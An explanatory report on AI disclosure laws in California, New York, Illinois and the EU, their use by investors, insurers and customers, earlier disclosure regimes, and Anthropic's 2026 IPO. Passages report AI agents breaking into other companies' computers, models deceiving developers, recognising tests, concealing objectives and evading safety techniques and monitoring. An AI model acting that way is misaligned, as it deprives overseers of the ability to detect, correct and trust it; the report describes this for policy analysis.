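# Investors, insurers and enterprise customers as users of mandated AI disclosures

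## What developers must disclose and who can read it

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and the states of California, New York and Illinois passed laws that require these companies to document how they handle catastrophic risk. Three documents matter most. A safety framework sets out how the company assesses and limits that risk. A transparency report accompanies each new model and covers its uses, its limits and the results of risk assessments. An incident report notifies a government body that something has gone seriously wrong.

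The American laws set no ceiling on how dangerous a model may be. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called its state's bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. The fines are also light, with California's capped at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue at which a company first becomes subject to the heaviest duties. Whether disclosure makes developers more careful therefore depends largely on what readers do with it. One hope is that investors, insurers and corporate customers, who have money at stake, will charge a risky developer more or refuse it funding, cover or contracts. The California legislature moved partway towards this idea by listing "accountability, competition, and public trust" among the benefits of transparency, but its law gives none of these three groups a task.

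### The American statutes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the template for the other two. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the statute in the AGORA database, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer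 or user.

Only large developers must publish a safety framework. It must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company must review the framework every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

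The transparency report is due by the time a model is released. For smaller frontier developers, it contains little more than the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and the restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may put this information in a system card, a technical document that many of them issued with new models before any law required it.

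Developers may redact these publications to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reasons for redacting allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalties, so an investor who relied on a false framework would have to seek compensation under other laws.

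Developers send two other documents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and these stay within government. Large developers send a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; and a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, an AI agent that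 breaks into another company's computers, as several did in 2026, would not necessarily qualify if nobody is killed or injured and the damage is well below a billion dollars.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds as California's statute and largely the same wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The framework must describe the developer's practices "in detail", words that California's statute lacks, and developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's insurers, but the act lets the office share them only with other government bodies. The office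 may also write rules that add publication duties, including for information about incidents after they occur, and this is the most obvious way outsiders could one day learn more.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) comes into force on the same day, and its duty to publish a framework begins on 1 January 2028. It too sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Developers must supply the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which would make them easier for analysts to collect.

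The larger change in Illinois is an annual independent audit, required from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this duty as having "no analog in California or New York law". An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but the enacted text does not. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had chosen that date to give a young auditing industry time to grow. In Illinois, the auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted material, though the developer can insist on reading rooms and forbid notes. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe material deviations, assess internal controls and explain the method. Within 30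 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy.

The auditor's report will be the only American document in which outsiders can read about a named company from someone other than the developer. But the auditor checks compliance with the act and with a framework that the developer wrote. A company with loose commitments can therefore pass without comment, while a company with strict ones can be cited for deviations.

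### The European duties

The EU AI Act imposes safety duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. *Article 55* requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. There is no revenue threshold. A voluntary code of practice gives the details, and its safety part is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Providers that don't sign the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The duties took effect in August 2025. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the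 Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Signatories must send their unredacted framework to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, within five business days of approving it. They must also send a Model Report for each model by the time it goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if they are acting in good faith and have sent an interim version. Only national security law can justify redactions. The Model Report must contain much more than an American transparency report. In it, the company must argue why the risks are acceptable and say under what conditions the argument would fail. It must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, compare the risk with and without safeguards, supply all relevant test results with at least five random samples from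 each test, and describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. This information would give an insurer a very good starting point for pricing a developer's liability.

The deadline for an initial incident report is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious damage to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A serious break-in by an AI agent could therefore have to be reported to the EU within five days even if it fell outside the American definition.

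Almost none of this information reaches outsiders. *Article 78* of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The code requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and lets them remove commercially sensitive material. Business customers that build a model into their own AI systems have a separate right to documentation under *Article 53* of the Act. The Commission reports that its AI Office has received information from providers and held technical discussions with them since August 2025. The best evidence on these companies' risks is therefore probably in that office's files, which investors and underwriters cannot consult.

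### What outsiders can read and compare

Incident reports are confidential in all of these jurisdictions. The three states exempt them from public-records laws, and the public will see only an annual summary that combines the incidents and removes names. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's a year after that. Neither Article 55 nor the code's commitment on incidents provides for a public summary. At the start of December 2026, no public summary was yet due in any of these jurisdictions.

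| Document | Who receives it | Public? | Comparable across companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (three states) | Any reader of the developer's website | Yes, with redactions | Hardly: each developer sets its own thresholds |
| Transparency report (three states) | Any reader of the developer's website | Yes, with redactions; risk assessments in summary | Basic facts yes, risk results no |
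| Summary of risk from internal use (three states) | State agency | No | No |
| Incident report (three states) | State agency | No; pooled annual summary without names | No |
| Audit report (Illinois, from 2028) | Developer, then the public and the state | Yes, with redactions | Partly: same legal duties, different frameworks |
| Framework and Model Report (EU) | AI Office | Summary at most, where necessary | No common format for risk estimates |
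| Incident report (EU) | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No | Only for the authorities |

An insurer could use a pooled summary to estimate how often serious incidents happen across the industry, but the summary cannot help anyone tell a careful developer from a careless one. The numbers will also be small. The experts who led the drafting of the European safety chapter assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

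The exemptions restrict what agencies release, but they do not prevent a developer from showing its own incident reports to an insurer or a large investor under a confidentiality agreement. An insurer or investor about to commit a great deal of money can ask for the reports. It would be relying on its bargaining power to get them, since the law only ensures that they exist.

Comparison is harder still because SB 53 prescribes no standard for assessing risk. The legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the operative sections require each large developer to describe its own approach, using thresholds it sets itself. Suppose one company sets its biological-weapons threshold at useful help to a novice, and another sets it at helping an expert design a new pathogen. Both can truthfully report that their latest model stays below the threshold, though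 the second company's model may be far more dangerous. New York and Illinois copy this structure. The European code lets developers express a risk estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format, in words or numbers. The Commission has standardised only incident reports, with a template that MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* describes, but those reports stay with the authorities.

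Disclosure could discourage testing and candour, which would be worse than readers learning nothing. A developer that tests harder will find more to report. If investors or customers treat a long list of worrying findings as a sign that a company is dangerous, they will penalise the candid developer, and others will learn to test less or write blander summaries. The ban on misleading statements limits how far they can go, but it does not require anyone to run a difficult test.

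Readers can still make some comparisons. They can see whether a company has loosened its framework over time, since the company has to publish the change and justify it. They can also see which developers gave outside evaluators access.

### Three users and five questions

An investor carries out checks, called due diligence, before deciding whether to fund a developer and at what valuation. An insurer decides whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions, a process called underwriting. It can respond to bad news by raising the premium, lowering the policy limit (the most it will pay) or adding an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy. Its client may be the developer or a deployer, a company that uses the model in its own products or operations. The deployer is also the third user of disclosures, as a buyer deciding which model to use and on what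 terms. It may demand an indemnity, a promise by the supplier to pay certain of its losses. In *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, the lawyers Peltz and Lawrence (2025) expected most New York businesses to escape direct regulation and to be affected by the act, if at all, through the checks they make on suppliers and through expectations about risk management.

For any of these decisions to restrain a developer, five things have to happen in turn. Each makes a question to ask of a particular case:

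1. Did the information reach the user, and did it come from a document that the law requires?
2. Did it bear on losses that the user itself would suffer?
3. Did the user change a price, a term or a choice because of it?
4. Did the cost fall on the developer?
5. Was the cost large enough to change plans for training more capable models?

Leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings, and newspapers report many incidents before any agency does. If a customer drops a supplier after reading the news, that is evidence that customers care about safety, but not that mandated disclosure adds anything. Transparency reports also come late, when a model is ready for release and the developer has already spent the money on training it. The state documents that cover models still used only inside the company are confidential.

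The laws are poorly matched to the losses that these users would bear themselves. They concern very large-scale harm to the public, and all three state acts exclude a fall in equity value from property damage. A shareholder can lose no more than their stake, however many people a disaster hurts. If the damages exceed the company's assets, the company cannot pay the excess, and the victims bear it. A shareholder may therefore believe a warning of catastrophe and still have little financial reason to act on the worst part of it. Insurers are in a similar position for losses above the policy limit. Enterprise customers mostly worry about smaller, more likely problems, such as leaked data or an agent that deletes files, and a catastrophic-risk assessment may be of little help with these.

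Even a clear reaction to a disclosure may not affect the developer. When an insurer excludes AI losses from a deployer's policy, the deployer bears the risk, and the developer is affected only if the deployer then buys less or bargains harder. A customer that moves to a rival takes revenue from one developer and gives it to another, which may be training an equally capable model.

The evidence for the last step has to be a changed plan, such as a delayed training run, a smaller order for computing power or a model held back for more testing. Higher costs alone are not enough, because a company with enough revenue or willing backers can pay a larger premium, accept a tougher contract and still start training its next model on schedule.

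## What earlier disclosure laws did to share prices and insurance

The AI disclosure laws are too new to have much of a record, but American companies have had to disclose other kinds of risk for decades. Factories have reported their releases of toxic chemicals since the late 1980s. Since 2003, when California's law took effect, companies have also had to notify people whose personal data is breached. The factory reports seem to have moved share prices a little, and emissions then fell substantially, though researchers disagree about whether one caused the other. The breach notices helped cyber insurance get started, but insurers have mostly priced it without looking closely at their clients' security.

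### Toxic releases and share prices

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986. Manufacturing plants with ten or more full-time employees must report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they released into the air, water or ground, if they made or used more than a set amount of it. The original list had more than 300 chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each plant, with the name of its parent company. According to *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, companies had to file a simple annual statement but did not have to reduce their releases.

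Nobody in the United States tracked toxic emissions before 1987, according to *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005). Investors could therefore learn something new from the first figures, which the EPA released on 19 June 1989. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) studied 436 companies that had reported their emissions to test whether investors cared about the figures.

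The test depends on a quantity called the abnormal return, which is a share's actual return minus the return that the movement of the whole market would lead one to expect. To find the expected return, a researcher looks at a stretch of trading before the event, usually 120 to 210 days, and estimates how strongly the share tends to move with the market. That estimate is the share's beta. Lanoie, Laplante and Roy (1997), in *Can Capital Markets Create Incentives for Pollution Control?*, review several such studies and set out the calculation, which amounts to this:

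abnormal return = actual return − [risk-free return + beta × (market return − risk-free return)]

The risk-free return, roughly what a government bill pays, is close to zero over a single day. Suppose a chemical company has a beta of 1.2 and the market rises by 0.5% on the day the company's emissions data are published. Its shares should rise by about 0.6%. If they rise by only 0.3%, the abnormal return is −0.3%, even though shareholders made money that day. For a company worth $1.5 billion, the shortfall is $4.5 million.

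Hamilton found effects of about this size, with abnormal returns of between −0.2% and −0.3% and an average loss of $4.1 million in market value per company on the day of the release. Companies lost about $236,000 more for each additional chemical they reported. Metal producers lost less, presumably because investors already considered them heavy polluters. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with higher figures.

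A fall of 0.3% is small compared with an ordinary day's price movements, but it was large compared with the fines of the time. According to Lanoie and colleagues, the average civil penalty in the EPA's cases in 1991 was $51,330, about an eightieth of the average loss that Hamilton measured. This comparison somewhat overstates the stock market's effect on companies, because a fine takes cash out of the company, whereas a fall in the share price takes value from its shareholders. The fall affects managers if they own shares or if shareholders complain, and the company pays for it only when it next sells stock.

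### Why emissions fell

Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, identified the companies whose share prices fell most on the day their Toxics Release Inventory figures became public. These companies later cut their emissions by more than others in the same industries. Konar and Cohen took this as consistent with the view that financial markets can give companies strong reasons to pollute less. Across the whole inventory, reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994.

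Of the older cases, this one comes closest to showing that a mandated disclosure influenced investors and that their reaction changed what companies did. But a company with embarrassing figures also attracts reporters, angry neighbours and inspectors, and the comparison cannot separate their influence from that of the share price. Cohen (2001), one of the two researchers, wrote in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* that nobody fully understood how the inventory had led companies to cut emissions. Investors might have expected clean-up costs, lost government contracts or closer attention from regulators, or they might have taken high emissions as a sign of poor management.

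Cohen also cited several studies of oil spills, prosecutions and other bad environmental news, which found that share prices fell by about as much as the fines and clean-up bills investors expected, with no further drop for damage to the company's reputation. If that is right, investors were mostly forecasting what courts and regulators would do, and a disclosure unlikely to lead to a fine or lawsuit would leave the share price where it was.

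Bui questioned whether the inventory had moved share prices at all. The usual statistical test treats each company's abnormal return as separate evidence, but all the companies' figures came out on the same day. Any other news that hurt oil or chemical shares that day would have hurt many of them together, and the test would have counted one event many times. Among companies that owned petroleum refineries, those that reported emissions had an average abnormal return of about −0.7% on the first release day, which was significant by the usual test. When Bui treated them as a single portfolio, so that a shared shock counted once, the evidence largely disappeared. Of the 50 days Bui examined around the annual releases, only four showed a significant abnormal return, and on two of those it was positive. Oil companies with nothing to report did about as well as those that reported emissions.

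The correction applies to Hamilton's method and to Konar and Cohen's, though Bui made it only for oil. Later work suggests that some effect remains elsewhere. In *On the Obligation to Provide Environmental Information in the 21st century*, Massier and Römer (2012) studied German companies when a European emissions register came out. They used a regression method suited to events that share a date and still found negative abnormal returns. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) compared three heavily polluting industries and found that investors reacted differently to each, with no reaction in pulp and paper. The effect was probably real but small in some industries and too weak to detect in others.

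Refineries did become much cleaner, and Bui looked for other reasons. Some states had added requirements or programs to the federal inventory. Refineries in states that had only asked for more reporting or offered companies technical help were no cleaner than those in states that had added nothing. But refineries were markedly cleaner after their state set a numerical target for cutting toxic releases. Spending on equipment to control ordinary air pollution, which the law already regulated strictly, also reduced toxic releases. Bui concluded that the inventory had probably helped to cut pollution mainly because state and local governments used its figures to write tougher rules.

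### Breach notices and the price of cyber insurance

Every American state now requires companies to notify people whose personal data has been exposed. Shareholders also read these notices. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, in *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (2006), found that a company's shares fell significantly on the day it announced a breach. The loss grew over the next day, then shrank until it was indistinguishable from zero. Bui's objection has less force here because breaches happen on different days. But a loss that fades this quickly gives managers little reason to spend heavily on security.

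Insurers made more lasting use of the notices, which helped determine what they were willing to cover. Cyber insurance pays a company's costs after its computers are attacked or fail, including claims from people outside the company. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the first policies mostly covered data breaches, because state law forced companies to report them and insurers therefore had at least some figures. Companies had no general duty to report ransomware, espionage or attacks that knocked their websites offline, and most kept quiet for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity.

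Earlier disclosure laws had much less influence on what a particular client paid for insurance. Insurers in the regulated part of the American market must file with state commissioners the text of each policy, the questionnaire for applicants and the formula for the premium. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, collected 235 of these filings, made in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. The policies were more alike than people in the industry had believed. The researchers found 17 kinds of covered loss in 67 policies, and had seen all 17 by the 37th policy.

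The questionnaires covered an applicant's organisation, technology, procedures and legal compliance, sometimes at length, but the pricing formulas used little of this information. Many insurers charged a flat rate based on the expected loss. Others adjusted that rate for the applicant's revenue or assets, its industry and the amount of cover it wanted. Only the more sophisticated formulas included particular security measures. Two retailers of the same size could therefore pay the same premium even if one protected its customers' data far better than the other.

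These findings leave out policies sold outside the regulated market, where insurers do not have to file their formulas. By some accounts, these policies make up a sizeable share of cyber insurance. Large companies with complicated risks may also have bargained over their security in ways the filings do not show. For ordinary clients, though, even a price that closely reflected their security would probably have given them little incentive to improve it. Romanosky and colleagues put the average premium at between $10,000 and $25,000 a year. A company paying $25,000 that earned a 20% discount for better security would save $5,000, less than the cost of employing one security engineer for a month.

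### Whether insurers made companies safer

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurers largely failed to reduce their clients' risk because of the way they did business. Insurers could learn from a questionnaire that a company used encryption, but seldom whether it had set the encryption up properly. An insurer that insisted on a closer inspection might lose the client to a competitor with a shorter questionnaire. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue or sector, and companies that spent money on better defences got little of it back.

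Insurers also had weak evidence about which defences worked, because their claims files often did not record which safeguards a company had in place when it was attacked. Insurers supplied lawyers to oversee the investigations, and some of these lawyers did not want such facts written down, in case someone suing the client obtained them. This might reduce what the client owed in court, but it also prevented anyone from learning how to stop later attacks. Talesh, in a book based on interviews, observation and a study of insurers' documents, similarly concludes that insurers' risk-management services reassured clients and the public but were largely symbolic.

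Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that insurers have recently begun to solve these problems. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up and so has an interest in the answer, but gives specific examples. Insurers now scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying on a yearly form. They also now agree on certain controls that clients must have, including multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone) and endpoint detection (software that watches laptops and servers for signs of an attack). Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, also credits insurers' worries with making multi-factor authentication standard, but gives no figures to support this.

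Both sides can find support in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. It describes an insurance market that took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to check what clients said about their security. But it also holds that underwriters' requirements largely determined what companies did about security while Congress passed only narrow laws on the subject.

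Separating the price of a policy from its conditions makes these accounts easier to reconcile. Insurers were bad at estimating how much safer a careful client was, which they needed to do to set a fair discount. An insurer can make multi-factor authentication a condition of cover without that estimate, as long as it has good reason to think the measure helps and some way to check that the client has it. The condition also gives the client a much stronger reason to act than a small discount would, because refusing means going without insurance.

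It is harder to say how much harm these conditions prevented. Multi-factor authentication might have spread anyway, as software companies made it easier to use and passwords kept leaking. Insurers became stricter on price because of ransomware, not because of the breach laws. In 2019 and 2020 ransomware claims rose far faster than insurers had expected, and insurers doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. Companies had mostly been free to keep ransomware attacks secret, so insurers learned the scale of the problem from the claims they paid.

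Trout credits breach-notification laws with making it harder for companies to hide incidents, which pushed insurers and their clients back towards preventing harm. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to collect reports on AI incidents early, and think cyber insurance would be stronger today if mandatory reporting had begun 20 years ago. Their disagreement with Trout is over what insurers would do with better data.

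### When disclosure changes behaviour

*Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of American transparency laws by the policy scholars Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, offers an explanation that fits both histories. It argues that disclosure changes behaviour when people can use the information in decisions they already make, and when the companies that disclose it notice the response and have a reason to adjust. A hygiene grade in a restaurant's window meets both conditions, because diners are already choosing where to eat and the owner can see the empty tables.

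The toxic-release figures came fairly close to this. Investors decide every day whether to hold a share, and managers can see its price. State officials were already writing pollution rules and could use the figures to set targets. Environmental managers told Cohen that they watched their competitors' figures closely to see who was leading, who was lagging and where their own companies stood.

Breach notices work less well. They reach customers after their data has gone, when they have little left to decide. Insurers still have a decision to make, but they can learn little about an applicant's defences from a notice about another company's breach last year. Companies also had difficulty noticing insurers' response, since their premiums often stayed the same after they improved their security. A requirement to install multi-factor authentication before renewal was easier to notice, because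 clients had to act on it.

Three features explain much of what success the older disclosures had, and the first is standard units. Every plant reported in pounds, so anyone could rank companies from the dirtiest to the cleanest. Lanoie and colleagues studied a contrasting case in British Columbia, where the environment ministry published a list of polluters about every six months from 1990. The list named companies that had broken a rule or caused concern, but it did not rank them, and a company missing from it was not necessarily clean. The first five lists had no significant effect on the share prices of the 19 listed companies as a group. Prices fell only after the second list, among companies that appeared on it more than once or appeared on every list.

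By contrast, when an American research group in the 1970s ranked companies in four industries by pollution, the worst-ranked lost the most market value. But nineteen companies is a small sample, and British Columbia's fines were also low, averaging less than C$2,000 per conviction over one six-month period in 1995 and 1996, so the ranking may explain only part of the difference.

A standard unit can also mislead. The inventory counts a pound of a mild irritant the same as a pound of a potent carcinogen, and a company can improve its figures by turning a polluting subsidiary into an outside supplier. Cohen found that securities analysts had little use for environmental disclosures in 2001, partly because the format did not help them judge companies accurately. The safety frameworks of frontier AI developers have no common unit.

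The older figures were also public and tied to a named company. Investors could not have decided which shares to sell from a national total for toxic releases. When the facts about cyberattacks stayed private, each insurer had to learn from its own claims, and lawyers kept some of the most useful details out of those. AI incident reports are confidential, so they are more like the information about ransomware attacks in the 2010s than the toxic-release figures.

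Finally, emissions and breaches are frequent. Plants release chemicals every year, and Bui describes work on the chemical industry which found that investors reacted to repeated releases because they could follow a company's record over time. Thousands of data breaches happen each year, enough for an insurer to set a rough average price even when it knows little about each client. When ransomware made that price wrong, claims came in quickly enough that insurers had to correct it. The AI laws are chiefly about rare catastrophes, which insurers cannot learn to price by waiting for claims.

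## Investors and Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began selling shares to the public in November 2026. In the weeks before the sale, investors could read an outside review of the company's risk assessment and a prospectus in which Anthropic warned that AI might threaten humanity's survival. The company sold its shares for more than it had planned to ask. Investors clearly worried about its growth and profit margins, but there is little sign that they used its safety documents to decide what to pay.

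### The safety documents

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Until Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026, the policy defined levels of dangerous capability, set out the safeguards each level required and included a commitment to pause development, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The version in force at the time of the listing, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), calls for risk reports, in which the company assesses how dangerous its models are, and sets rules for redacting the reports and having outsiders review them.

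In August the company published one of these, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Much of it concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that the danger is low because its models probably can't do much serious harm without anyone noticing, and the misalignment it already knows about should cause little harm. It also thinks it is very unlikely to have missed a severe kind that affects everything a model does. It adds that if it is wrong, monitoring and other safeguards would probably still prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also lists reasons for doubt, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities might change suddenly as the models grow.

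An investor would have trouble using the main conclusions in a valuation, because they are expressed in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and a valuation needs a probability and a loss in dollars.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders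 would suppose.

The review was fairly light. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks.

METR got much more access for two documents it published on 5 November, five days before Anthropic set a price range for its shares. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Outsiders will find the evidence harder to judge because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted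 most of what the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

Investors could also read about this in the mainstream press. On the same day, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. A shareholder might reasonably take this as good news, even if a safety researcher found it alarming, because a company that develops models faster than its rivals should sell more of them.

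### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June. It made the document public on 26 October as its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that risk warnings took up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages.

Anthropic warned investors about competition, regulation and the economy, as most companies do, but added that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern it said existed even among its own staff. It wrote that increasingly autonomous systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also discussed the misuse of its models for cyberattacks and biological harm, its dispute with the Pentagon, and the possibility that the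 whole insurance industry could not cover the losses from a catastrophe.

The warnings about Anthropic's own models are more specific. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does an increasing amount of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could damage that research or introduce weaknesses into the next generation of models. Anthropic also told investors that its models had gotten better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

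Anthropic gave investors little reason to expect it to slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company would accept outside evaluators on its premises even if its rivals did not, but would limit the pace of new capabilities only if the whole industry did. Its business plan depends on AI that helps build better AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals without this. Still, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance shareholders' profits against the interests of others and its stated public purpose. This gives the directors some legal room to delay or withhold a profitable model they consider dangerous.

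Critics disagreed about how frank the prospectus was. Nolan thought it contained perhaps the wildest risk disclosures from any company going public. Mowshowitz complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, and played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that it said little about the risks to anyone other than investors, and called for a second kind of prospectus.

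These judgements are compatible because a prospectus is written to tell buyers how they could lose money. Anthropic had to explain that a catastrophe could harm its business, but did not have to estimate how many people might die in one.

The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are weak evidence of how likely its managers think the events are. The State of AI, a news site, points out that talk of existential risk had long done Anthropic little harm and had even helped its brand, whereas a company is legally liable for what it writes in a prospectus. That liability is a reason to take the warnings seriously, but it also encourages lawyers to include every danger they can think of, because a shareholder who loses money can sue over a risk the company left out and will find it much harder to sue over one it described at length.

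The danger had already been reported by then. On 10 September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) presented mock risk factors for Anthropic and OpenAI, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives".

### The price and the valuations

On 10 November Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share (Morrow and Gold, 2026, *Anthropic to seek $1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO*). On 18 November it set the price at $83. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) put the proceeds at more than $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in an IPO before selling extra shares. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, though its total later rose to $85.7 billion when its banks used an option to sell extra shares.

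Trading began on 19 November, and the shares closed that day at $97.17, up 17%, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

News outlets reported valuations from just under $1 trillion to $2 trillion during the year, mostly because they used different dates and share prices. The $1.5 trillion figure is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares the company would have to issue if, for example, employees exercised their options. Dividing it by $83 a share gives about 18 billion shares, and the same number of shares accounts for the other figures from November.

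| Valuation | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| $965 billion | Last private funding round before the listing |
| $2 trillion | Target that the press reported before the prospectus came out |
| $1.4 trillion | Top of the proposed range, at $78 a share |
| $1.5 trillion | Offering price of $83 a share |
| About $1.76 trillion | First day's close of $97.17, with the same number of shares |

At $83 a share, $81.3 billion buys about 980 million shares, or roughly 5% of the company. The price therefore reflects the views of the people who most wanted that small number of shares. Before trading began, someone who thought Anthropic too dangerous to own could decline to buy, but had no ordinary way to bet against the company and push the price down.

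The buyers also paid a price that assumed Anthropic would do very well. In June, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, had estimated the company's value under several forecasts. In the most optimistic one, Anthropic would have revenue of $400 billion to $500 billion in 2030 and be worth between $1.15 trillion and $1.65 trillion (Rolfes, 2026, *Anthropic*). The company's value was within that range at the offering price and above it at the first day's close, although five months of further growth may have justified a higher estimate.

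### How much the AI laws contributed

Very little of what investors learned about Anthropic's risks came from the new AI laws alone.

| Information | Why it was public |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | California law since January 2026, but Anthropic had published one voluntarily since 2023 |
| August risk report | A commitment in Anthropic's own framework |
| METR's reviews | Voluntary cooperation between Anthropic and METR |
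| Warnings about catastrophe and the models' behaviour | Securities law, where the risk matters to investors |
| Revenue, share classes and voting rights | Securities law |
| Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Not public: confidential reports to California |

California's law may have made the voluntary documents more dependable. It requires a large developer to follow its published framework, so the state's Attorney General could act if Anthropic promised a risk report but didn't produce it. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies. But investors would probably have seen nearly the same documents without the law, since Anthropic had advertised its safety work for years.

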